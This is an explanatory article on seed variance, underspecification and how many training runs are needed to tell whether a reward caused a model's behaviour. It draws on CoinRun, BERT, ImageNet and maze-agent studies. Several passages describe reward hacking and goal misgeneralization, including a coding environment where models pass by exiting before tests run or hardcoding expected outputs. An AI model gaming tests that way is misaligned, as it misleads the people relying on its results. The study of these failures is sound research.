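# Seed variance, underspecification and statistical power when models are retrained to test the effect of a reward

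## Comparing training runs that differ in their reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that scores what it did. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes, stored in the parameters of a neural network. Developers train game-playing agents this way, and also large language models. For a language model, the action is a piece of text, and the reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether generated code passes its tests.

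When a trained policy misbehaves, the reward is an obvious possible cause. A direct test is to correct the reward, retrain, and check whether the misbehaviour remains. But training is partly random, and two runs with the same reward can produce policies that act quite differently. Misbehaviour that disappears after the correction might therefore also have disappeared if the model had been retrained with the original reward.

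A run is one complete training of a model from a stated starting point, and an arm is all the runs trained under one of the competing rewards. Much of the chance in a run comes from a random number generator, which sets initial parameters, shuffles the training data and picks among possible actions. The generator is a deterministic program, and the number that starts it is the seed. The same seed gives the same "random" choices every time, which is why *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) describes machine learning systems as "deterministically random".

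### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. In their standard set-up, the coin was always at the far right during training, next to a wall. The agents became good at the game, but when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents mostly ran straight past it to the right-hand end.

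Levels with the coin at the end are in distribution, meaning that they resemble what the agent saw in training, even if the level is new. Levels with a moved coin are out of distribution because they differ systematically from the training levels. An agent that misses the moved coin still clears the obstacles and dodges the enemies. It seems to have learned "go right" instead of "get the coin", and both goals produce the same behavior on the training levels. Langosco and colleagues also tested another explanation, that the agent was heading for the wall. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent continued through it all 114 times it got there.

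This is goal misgeneralization, in which a model trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. The CoinRun reward was correct, since agents received it only for getting the coin, but in every training level going right also led to the coin. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably.

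Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe training as a search for a setting of the network's parameters that scores well on the training data. Two settings can both score well there but behave differently on the test data, a condition known as underspecification. Which one training returns depends on the model's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that its design and training algorithm favour, and on "random effects" such as the random initialization of the parameters. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model keeps the capabilities it would need for the intended goal and its behaviour fits some other goal. When they flipped one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a failure to generalize but not goal misgeneralization, because the agent's behaviour did not fit any goal.

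The "random effects" make retraining results hard to interpret. If inductive biases alone determined the learned goal, the agent would learn the same goal in every run, and one run would be as informative as fifty. CoinRun may be close to that case. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across several seeds. In a replication averaged over 10 seeds, with 1,000 test episodes for each, Shah and colleagues found that agents trained in the standard way earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

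Other cases look less uniform. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) adapted the coin experiment to language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A, so the reward was right on every example but could not distinguish solving the problem from picking A. They then tested the models on problems with the answers shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A about 99% of the time and got 26% right, while the same model trained on shuffled answers chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. On roughly 29% of the test problems, the biased model's written reasoning contained the correct number but the model still chose a wrong option, usually A, so it had kept much of its arithmetic ability. Some larger Qwen2.5 models barely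 learned the shortcut under the same reward. The strength and timing of the shortcut also varied between seeds, but the experiment used at most three seeds per model, so it gives only a rough idea of how much.

### When the reward itself is wrong

Reward hacking is the other familiar way to get competent behaviour that nobody wanted. The model obtains high reward by exploiting a fault in the reward, without doing the intended task. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recalls a boat-racing game in which the boat speeds in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. Such faults can be hard to foresee. In April 2026 OpenAI explained that several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins because a reward model built to encourage a "Nerdy" persona happened to give higher scores to text that mentioned such creatures.

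Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization are easy to distinguish in principle. A model that hacks its reward scores well on that reward while doing the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues point out that a model with a misgeneralized goal instead scores badly on its own training reward once it is out of distribution. For example, the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin earns no reward. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two failures by the feedback, which is incorrect in reward hacking but only underspecified in goal misgeneralization.

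A developer looking at a finished policy may have much less evidence about what caused its behavior. Suppose a designer carelessly gives a reward of 10 for reaching the right-hand end of a CoinRun level, with or without the coin. An agent trained on that reward would also run past a moved coin. The reward would be the cause this time, but nobody could tell the two agents apart by watching them play.

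Correcting the invented reward has no effect as long as the coin is at the end of every training level, because the careless reward and the correct one are then given on the same occasions and the training algorithm receives the same signal. A correction can make a difference only if the two rewards differ in some training situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls situations that separate the true goal from a proxy "distinguishing levels". Its method relies on a trustworthy reward in those levels, but the paper concedes that in practice these are the levels where a reward may well be wrong.

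### Training again with the reward corrected

Researchers have long built flawed rewards on purpose to study them. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes nine, spread over four environments. In each case, the researchers trained an agent on the flawed reward and then measured its performance by the true one. A retraining comparison adds a second arm that trains on the corrected reward. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example with language models. Its training environment contains 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Loopholes let a model earn reward by making the program exit before any test runs or by hardcoding the outputs that the tests expect. The control models train in the same environment with the loopholes patched.

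To say what such a comparison measures, let Y(r, s) be the behavioural score of the run with reward r and chance factors s. In the coin example, Y might be the share of test levels on which the agent skips the coin and goes to the end. The notation follows Sharma, who takes the seed to fix every chance factor in a simulation. For large models s has to be broader than the seed. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, found that small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic could redirect training even with the seed held fixed. The effect of the reward is then

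Δ = average over s of [ Y(flawed, s) − Y(intended, s) ]

The difference inside the brackets is the effect of the reward for one random draw. It can vary between draws and may change sign. The average is the quantity of interest because a developer who trains a new model will get a new s and has no say in which. In medicine, nobody can observe both terms for the same patient, because the patient either took the drug or did not. Researchers training models can repeat a run with the same seed and a different reward, but how much noise this pairing removes depends on how similar the two runs stay during training.

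### One run under each reward

Training is expensive. A single CoinRun agent took Langosco and colleagues about 30 hours on a graphics processor, and a large language model takes vastly more. So the tempting design is one run with the flawed reward and one with the intended reward. If their chance factors s₁ and s₂ are independent, the lab observes

D = Y(flawed, s₁) − Y(intended, s₂)

On average D equals Δ, but each score varies around the mean of its arm with a run-to-run standard deviation σ, assumed here to be the same in both arms. When one independent quantity is subtracted from another, their variances add, so the variance of D is σ² + σ² = 2σ². Its standard deviation is therefore σ√2, about 1.41 times that of a single score.

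Feng and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, with the same reward each time, and recorded how often it acknowledged a failed attempt as a failure. The rate ranged from 25.7% to 90.3% across runs, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%. Twenty draws from a bell curve span about 3.7 standard deviations on average, so σ for the acknowledgement rate must be near 17 percentage points, and the standard deviation of the difference between two runs, σ√2, near 24. If someone had changed the reward between two of these runs in a way that had no effect, the acknowledgement rates would still have differed by 24 points or more about one time in three.

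A lab with a single pair of runs cannot estimate σ, because that takes at least two runs under the same conditions and each arm has only one. A 30-point difference fits a 30-point effect with no noise about as well as it fits no effect with a σ of 30 points. Testing the two policies on more levels would measure their behavior more precisely, but it would not show what another run would do.

People do mix up these two kinds of error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) acknowledges that the project had been comparing the scores of different training recipes on the untested assumption that running one recipe twice would give the same score. When the researchers varied only the seed, the spread between runs was about twice the error they would normally have quoted.

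Using a handful of runs does not eliminate the problem either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained ten agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, with identical settings and different seeds, and split them into two groups of five. A two-sample t-test, averaged over the course of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. By the usual standards, this would be a clear difference between two treatments, although both groups received the same one. The result shows that different seeds can produce such a difference, but not how often, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways.

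The arithmetic is easiest to follow when the outcome is a plain yes or no. Suppose that a run either learns the wrong goal or does not, that 30% of runs learn the wrong goal, and that this figure is the same under both rewards. The reward then has no effect on the failure. A lab that trains one independent run under each reward will see one of four results:

| Run with flawed reward | Run with intended reward | Probability | What it looks like |
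|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Right goal | 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% | The correction fixed the failure |
| Right goal | Wrong goal | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% | The correction caused a failure |
| Wrong goal | Wrong goal | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | The reward was not the cause |
| Right goal | Right goal | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | There is no failure to explain |

The two runs disagree 42% of the time. In 21% of cases they show the pattern that seems to prove the reward caused the behavior, although by construction the reward has no effect on it.

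That pattern is some evidence that the reward causes the failure, but not much to base a decision on. In the most favourable case, the flawed reward always produces the failure and the corrected reward never does. The pattern would then appear every time, compared with 21% of the time if the reward made no difference, so seeing it favours a reward effect by a factor of a little under five. With a more modest effect, such as failure in 60% of runs under the flawed reward and 30% under the corrected one, the pattern appears 42% of the time and the factor drops to two.

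The table applies when neither run's outcome is known in advance. Usually, though, the run with the flawed reward has already failed, and someone proposes retraining for that reason. The comparison then provides weaker evidence. If the failure appears in 30% of runs regardless of the reward, a corrected run will be clean 70% of the time. A clean result therefore raises the odds that the reward caused the failure by at most a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

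All of these figures depend on the 30%, which was made up for the example. If the flawed reward produced the failure in practically every run, a single clean run after the correction would be hard to attribute to luck. The easiest way to find out how often the failure occurs is often to repeat the run with the flawed reward before correcting it.

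## Why identical training can produce different behaviour on new inputs

If some runs under one reward learn the right goal and others the wrong one, the training data must be compatible with both. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this situation in image recognition, medicine and language in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a pipeline, the full procedure for training and validating a model, "underspecified" when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. Any one finished model has a definite behaviour, but the same procedure could just as well have produced a model that behaves differently.

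An underspecified training problem is like a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, including (10, 0) and (3, 7). Adding 2x + 2y = 20 rules none of them out, because it is the same equation multiplied by two. An equation with new information, such as x − y = 4, leaves only (7, 3). Large training sets can have the same weakness. The 100,000 standard CoinRun training levels are like one equation repeated, because none of them distinguishes getting the coin from going right.

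### A rule about colour or a rule about shape

A small example shows how training ends up with one solution rather than another. Suppose the training pictures contain only red circles, with the label +1, and blue squares, with the label −1. For each picture a model receives two numbers: c is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and h is +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. It computes the score

f = w₁c + w₂h

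and the sign of f gives its answer. Training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ to bring the scores as close as possible to the labels.

Colour and shape always agree in these pictures, so every score is either w₁ + w₂ or −(w₁ + w₂). The training loss, which measures the gap between scores and labels, depends only on the sum of the weights and is zero whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0) use only colour and the weights (0, 1) use only shape. Both classify every new red circle and blue square correctly, but they give opposite answers for a red square, whose score is w₁ − w₂.

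Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. Here the two weights have the same effect, so they change by the same amount at every step, and the difference w₁ − w₂ stays constant. A run that starts from (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3) and puts the red square with the red circles, while one that starts from (−0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.3, 0.7) and puts it with the blue squares. If the seed draws both starting weights from the same distribution, half of all runs will classify by colour and half by shape. Tests on pictures like the training ones cannot distinguish the two kinds of run.

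If colour is a stronger signal, with c equal to +3 or −3, the colour weight has three times as much effect on the loss and grows three times as fast. When the weights start very close to zero, every run ends near (0.3, 0.1). The red square then scores 3 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8, so every run classifies it by colour. The pure shape rule (0, 1) still fits the training data perfectly, but these runs never reach it. The data are as ambiguous as before, but the seed no longer matters because the algorithm's inductive bias determines which rule the model learns.

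Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, found something close to this second case in real networks. They made collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, each of the four predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained in the standard way relied on the handwritten digit alone. Their accuracy was 99.8% when only that digit predicted the label, and about 50%, or chance, when only one of the other pictures did.

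The researchers then trained eight models together, with penalties that pushed them to use different features. After some fine-tuning, the best model for each picture reached 99.7% accuracy on the digit, 90.9% on the house number, 81.4% on clothing and 67.4% on vehicles, about as good as training directly for that picture. Models could learn the other three rules, but ordinary retraining would not have led them to do so.

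The formal definition in *Predicting is not Understanding* does not mention seeds at all. It takes the largest set of models that have low loss on training and validation data but give different answers out of distribution, and asks what share of the space of possible models this set fills. (The definition requires any two models in the set to disagree on nearly every new input. With yes-or-no labels that is too strict, since three models cannot all disagree about one input, but the idea is clear enough.)

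Whether chance or bias decides which generalization a network learns can depend on the type of network. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, describe an earlier experiment in which six types of network were each trained 100 times on an artificial training set that fitted two generalizations. Some types made the same generalization in run after run, while for others some runs strongly favoured one generalization and some the other.

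### Equal on the standard test, unequal on a harder one

D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences in full-size networks using stress tests, which test a model on inputs that differ from the training data in some chosen way. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. The standard deviation of accuracy across the 50 models was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet test pictures and 2.4 points on pixelated versions. For the other corruptions they list, it was between 0.3 and 0.8 points.

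D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained to detect diabetic eye disease in retina photographs, and in others trained to identify skin conditions. Models that differed only in their seed were about equally good on the standard test. The retina models differed more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from training, and the skin models' accuracy also varied when the researchers measured it separately for each skin type. A clinic with the unfamiliar camera could therefore get a better or worse model, and the usual validation would not show which. The researchers also tested versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on tasks such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. Versions with similar test scores differed in how much they relied on stereotypes about gender and occupation.

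McCoy and colleagues found much larger differences. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples. On held-out examples from MNLI, the dataset used for the fine-tuning, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On swaps of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Over the whole category of pairs in which shared words are misleading, it ranged from 5% to 55%. The difference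 in swap accuracy between two independent runs has a standard deviation of 17 × √2, or about 24 points, although no two runs differed by more than 1.2 points on MNLI.

Every run made the same mistake on passive sentences. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers, but no run got more than 4% of such sentences right. How a run handled swaps, by contrast, depended largely on chance, even though the training was the same.

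McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many local minima of the loss about equally easily, where a local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change would improve. Small random differences between runs would then decide which minimum each run reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), gives this some support. They grouped the same 100 models by whether they lay in the same basin, a region of weight settings with low loss, and got essentially the same two groups as when sorting the models by their success on the misleading word overlaps. The weaker models seem to have learned a different strategy, not just a noisier version of the same one.

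### How much of the spread is noise in the test

Models can get different test scores without differing in quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small network on the CIFAR-10 image classification dataset 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the average model classified 94.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly. The standard deviation between runs was 0.15 points, and the highest and lowest scores were 1.4 points apart.

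Jordan split the test images into two halves to check whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. Runs in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so their advantage came almost entirely from which images they were tested on.

Whether a run classifies one image correctly is almost independent of whether it classifies another correctly. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one particular image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of runs would get both right. The actual share was 21.83%. A run's test score therefore behaves like the total of 10,000 coin flips, each with its own bias. Some runs score higher than others by chance, but a high score on one test set does not predict a high score on the next.

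This gives a way to separate noise from real differences. Let pᵢ be the share of runs that get test image i wrong, and n the number of images. Independent errors alone would give the test score a variance of (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Whatever variance remains comes from differences that would persist on an endless supply of similar images:

real variance ≈ observed variance − (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The exact estimator multiplies the right-hand side by n/(n − 1), which makes no practical difference with 10,000 images. On CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and 0.145 would be expected if errors were independent. The square root of the difference between their squares is about 0.034, or 0.033 in Jordan's unrounded calculation, so the runs were practically equal on images like the training ones. D'Amour and colleagues had similarly found, using a permutation test, that the differences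 between their models on the ordinary ImageNet test were consistent with chance.

Jordan's result applies to stable training that has run to completion. After only 4 passes through the data, the real standard deviation on CIFAR-10 was 0.52 points. Fine-tuning can also be unstable. Over 1,000 runs on a paraphrase-recognition task, the real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller version of BERT and 2.08 for the larger one.

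Distribution shift is the other exception, and it matters more for retraining tests. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and applied the same correction to five test sets:

| Test set | How it relates to the training pictures | Real standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | Same distribution | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | New pictures meant to match the original distribution | 0.071 points |
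| ObjectNet | Shifted: objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R | Shifted: artistic renditions | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Shifted: sketches | 0.257 points |

A seed that did well on one shifted test set did not reliably do well on another. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet. Only ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like pictures, were more than slightly correlated, and accuracy on one explained just 14% of the variance in accuracy on the other.

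Jordan says the cause of this extra variance is unknown, but in an appendix he points to a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. They analysed a simple model, similar to the colour-and-shape example, and found that the starting weights affect behaviour more on inputs outside the range of the training data.

Jordan's findings do not really conflict with those of D'Amour and colleagues. Underspecification requires runs to be equivalent in distribution, and Jordan shows that they are closer to equivalent than their raw test scores suggest. He also finds that they perform differently under shift, but the differences are much smaller. His largest standard deviation under shift is a quarter of a point, compared with 2.4 points on pixelated pictures and 17 on BERT's sentence swaps. One likely reason is that a test like ImageNet-Sketch averages over many kinds of object, while the sentence swaps all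 depend on one rule that a run may or may not have learned.

Jordan's check also helps interpret a more recent result. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits, changing only the seed. For 100 test images, they used verification software to try to prove that no pixel change below a certain size would alter the network's answer. The share of images with such a proof is the network's certified robustness. Across the ten networks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At the most revealing size of change, certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks.

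The networks' test accuracies are close together partly because Le and Cao stopped each run once its accuracy reached 99.4%. But the spread in robustness is far too large to be noise in the test. If results on the 100 images were independent, noise would produce a standard deviation of at most about 5 points. Networks that were more robust on the first 50 images were also more robust on the other 50, with a correlation of 0.986 between the two sets of scores.

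The results were less clear for networks that detect frost in images of the Martian surface. The standard deviation was between 5 and 12 points, depending on the size of the change, and the correlation between the two halves fell as low as 0.31. Le and Cao take this as a warning that a seed that does well once may not do well again. It is also roughly what we would expect if having only 100 images caused a good part of the spread at most of the sizes tested.

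### Reward models depend on their seeds too

In all these experiments the labels stayed the same from run to run. When developers train language models, the reward often comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which one they would prefer. Training a reward model is also underspecified. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 were nearly equally accurate on held-out data. For example, the largest reward models for summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

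These held-out comparisons contain ordinary responses, but a reward model in use scores responses that were selected for their high scores. The researchers first tested a simple form of this selection by generating several responses to a prompt and keeping the one that a given reward model scored highest. Other reward models gave that response a lower score, and the drop was much bigger for those with a different pretraining seed than for those with the same one. With 16 candidates, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies, and at every model size.

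Eisenstein and colleagues then trained policies by reinforcement learning. On the summaries, the reward models agreed less and less about the policy's outputs as training went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original policy was weak. Agreement was again lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds than between those that shared one. They conclude that the policy becomes closely fitted to the particular reward model used to train it. The seed used to pretrain the reward model, before any training on human preferences, can thus affect how the final policy behaves.

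Combining several reward models helps somewhat. In the test with several candidate summaries, the response chosen by a single large reward model beat the original policy's response 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. Averaging five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later methods that try to make the ensemble more varied or reduce the compute needed to run it.

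But averaging cannot remove an error that the reward models share. Under the ensemble, the proportion of assistant replies written as lists rose to roughly 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Like BERT's mistake about passives, these faults do not go away with more seeds.

Chance differences between reward models make it harder to say what "the same reward" means in a retraining comparison. Suppose a lab repairs a fault in its preference data, trains a new reward model on the repaired data and uses that model to train a new policy. The new reward model differs from the old one both in its data and in the chance factors in its training. If the new policy behaves better, either difference could be the reason. To find out, the lab would also need to train several reward models on the unrepaired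 data, train a policy with each and see how much the policies vary.

### Checking whether two runs are equivalent

If a lab compares a run trained with the flawed reward to one trained with the intended reward, equal training scores don't establish that the runs differ only in the correction. Both runs learned to do the training task, but they may have learned to do it in different ways. Any two of the 100 BERT models would have passed the same check. In reinforcement learning, the difference can extend to the goal itself, as it does in some agents trained on mazes.

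Choosing the run with the best held-out score to represent each arm does not solve the problem either. Teney and colleagues used a benchmark for detecting tumours in tissue images, with test images from hospitals that were absent from training. Accuracy on images from the training hospitals did not predict accuracy at the new ones, and even the models that did best on one set of new hospitals were usually not the best on another. Accuracy on a small labelled sample from the test hospitals, fewer than 1,000 images, was a much better predictor. It had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the remaining images from those hospitals.

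The lab likewise has to estimate the run-to-run standard deviation σ from the behaviour it cares about. An estimate from the ordinary ImageNet test would have been off by a factor of 24 for pixelated pictures. A single striking example is even weaker evidence. Jordan's CIFAR-10 runs had practically the same overall accuracy, yet for any two of them there was a 46% chance (2 × 0.362 × 0.638) that one would get the 36.2% image right and the other would get it wrong. A prompt that the old model fails and the retrained one handles correctly may be no more informative than that image.

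Runs with different seeds can agree even when the training data supports several rules. Every standard run on the collages used the handwritten digit, although the data supported three other rules equally well. How much the runs vary also depends on how much of the training the lab repeats. On the tumour benchmark, the original researchers trained complete networks with ten seeds, and accuracy at the new hospitals varied widely. When Teney and colleagues kept the internal features of one of those networks fixed and retrained only the final layer, the seed made almost no difference. Labs that start every run from one base model also hold part of the chance variation fixed. McCoy and colleagues did this with BERT, and they suspect that their 100 models would have differed even more if each had been pretrained separately.

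## Maze agents that learn different goals under different seeds

The BERT models show that the seed can determine which rule a classifier learns. Testing whether it can also determine what an agent pursues requires training many agents on the same task, then giving them a choice that the training left open. Langosco and colleagues set up such a choice by rewarding agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line at a random spot in a maze, then replacing it in the test with a red line and a yellow gem. An agent could then match its old goal in shape or colour, but not both. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 tests, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted lines.

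In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the experiment with more than 1,000 agents. The reward was always correct, and within each batch only the seed differed.

### A smaller maze and two measurements

The original set-up was too slow for this, at about 40 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) per agent. It also shrank each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent received it. In a sample of 100 large mazes, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. An agent could therefore go to the gem because the line was invisible, rather than because it preferred colour to shape.

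Ramanauskas and Şimşek fixed the maze at 5 × 5 squares and redrew the objects in matching pure colours. They also removed dead ends so that an agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. With these changes, a training run took about 40 GPU minutes, one sixtieth of the original time. The first agent they trained to find a yellow line preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment.

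The researchers tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels and measured its capability and its preference. Capability is the average number of steps the agent takes to reach an object. A trained agent needs about 4 steps, and an agent moving at random needs about 96. The average can mislead if an agent solves most levels quickly and gets stuck in the rest, but this rarely happened. Preference is the share of levels in which the agent reaches a given object before the other one.

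A preference of 80% counts as complete because, in such a small maze, an agent heading for one object often steps on the other along the way. To measure how often, the researchers put an invisible object in the maze with a yellow line. The agent stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line about 20% of the time. An agent that heads only for the gem should therefore reach it first about 80% of the time, and one that heads only for the line should reach the gem first about 20% of the time. With 1,000 levels, the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, so noise in the test does not explain a gap of tens of points between two agents.

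### A red line and a green line

Most of the 100 agents in the first batch strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line and remained capable. Several were just as capable but had no preference. The seed did not seem to matter much.

The researchers then tested the same 100 agents with a green line instead of the red one. Many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem, and most agents remained capable. If the split were even, a lab that trained one agent before and one after a reward change that had no effect would see the preferred object switch half the time.

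Only the test had changed. As with the shifted ImageNet tests, σ depends on the choice of test. Langosco and colleagues tested with a red line, which may be why they found the preference for the gem consistent across seeds.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the split to the way computers store colour. A picture reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green with no blue. A yellow line therefore appears in two of the grids, or channels, and an agent can find it using either. On a black background, the objects look like this:

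| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Line | Line |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |

A green line looks exactly like the training line to an agent that uses only the green channel, while the gem has the wrong shape, so the agent should choose the line. The same agent cannot see a red line, so it should choose the gem over a red line. An agent that uses only the red channel should do the opposite in both tests. Both agents earn the same reward in training, just as the colour rule and the shape rule had the same loss in the example with red circles and blue squares. An apparent preference for shape or colour may therefore depend on which channel the agent happened to learn from.

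The first batch of mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours were unevenly spread over the three channels, which could explain why the red and green lines gave such different results. The researchers trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the two results became much more similar. When these agents had to choose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels.

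If the account is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. A linear regression of the second preference on the first gave an R² of 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75. The researchers call the relationship reasonably strong but weaker than they expected.

Noise in the test is too small to explain much of the other 44%. The relationship may not be linear, but some agents clearly do not fit the account. Agent-8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent using only the green channel would not see the red line. The researchers suggest that Agent-8894 may have learned the shape and also have a weaker preference for green.

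Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another batch of 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected no misgeneralization because the line appeared in only one color channel. But when offered a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split about evenly, and the researchers say they cannot explain this. One possibility, which they did not test, is that each agent's response to the green part of the yellow line still depended on its random starting weights, because the goal never appeared in the green channel during training.

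It is debatable whether agents that use different channels have different goals or only recognize the same goal in different ways. By the behavioural standard of Shah and colleagues, the goals differ, since each agent keeps its capabilities and acts as if it were pursuing a different object. Either way, a designer who wanted lines gets an agent that goes to the green line from one seed and an agent that goes to the gem from another.

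### When an average describes no run

Suppose half the agents in a batch reach the green line first 80% of the time and the other half do so 20% of the time. The average preference is 50%, the same as in a batch made up entirely of indifferent agents, even though no agent in this batch is indifferent. The real maze batches contained some agents of each kind, so only a plot of the individual runs shows what happened.

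More generally, if a share p of runs falls in a cluster with average score a and the rest in a cluster with average score b, then

mean = p·a + (1 − p)·b

variance = p(1 − p)(a − b)² + the average variance within the clusters

In the example, σ is at least 30 points even if every agent's preference equals its cluster's average. If a corrected reward reduced p from 50% to 30%, the mean would fall by 12 points, from 50% to 38%, although no agent would have a preference near either figure. The correction would have changed how often training produces each kind of agent without changing either kind.

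In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues found similar clusters in image recognition. They fine-tuned pretrained networks to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same or different, then tested them on three kinds of object not used in fine-tuning. They ran each combination of network and training set with five seeds. The combination that generalized best, a vision transformer trained on pairs of squiggles, scored close to 100% on all three tests with four seeds and much lower on all three with the fifth. The second-best combination, a convolutional network trained on handwritten characters, scored above 80% with three seeds and much lower with the other two.

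The starting weights were the same for every seed, so only the order of the training examples varied. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that this order determines whether a model finds the general solution.

Their main results are medians over the five seeds. For the vision transformer, the medians on the three tests average 97.8%. Unlike the mean, the median here is close to what most runs scored, but it doesn't reflect the run that failed. Five runs are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, since one failure in five gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 72%.

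The problem also affects comparisons between conditions. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines models that learn to add numbers and are then tested on longer numbers than those in training. Some seeds produce models that succeed and others produce models that fail. As the models get larger, the probability of success rises gradually, but the most common outcome switches from failure to success at a certain size. A researcher who trains one model per size will usually see the most common outcome, and may conclude that the ability appears suddenly. The paper's remedy is to estimate the probability of success separately from the scores of the successful runs. In a retraining comparison, a small correction to the reward could likewise seem to flip the behaviour when it had only lowered the failure rate from just above one half to just below.

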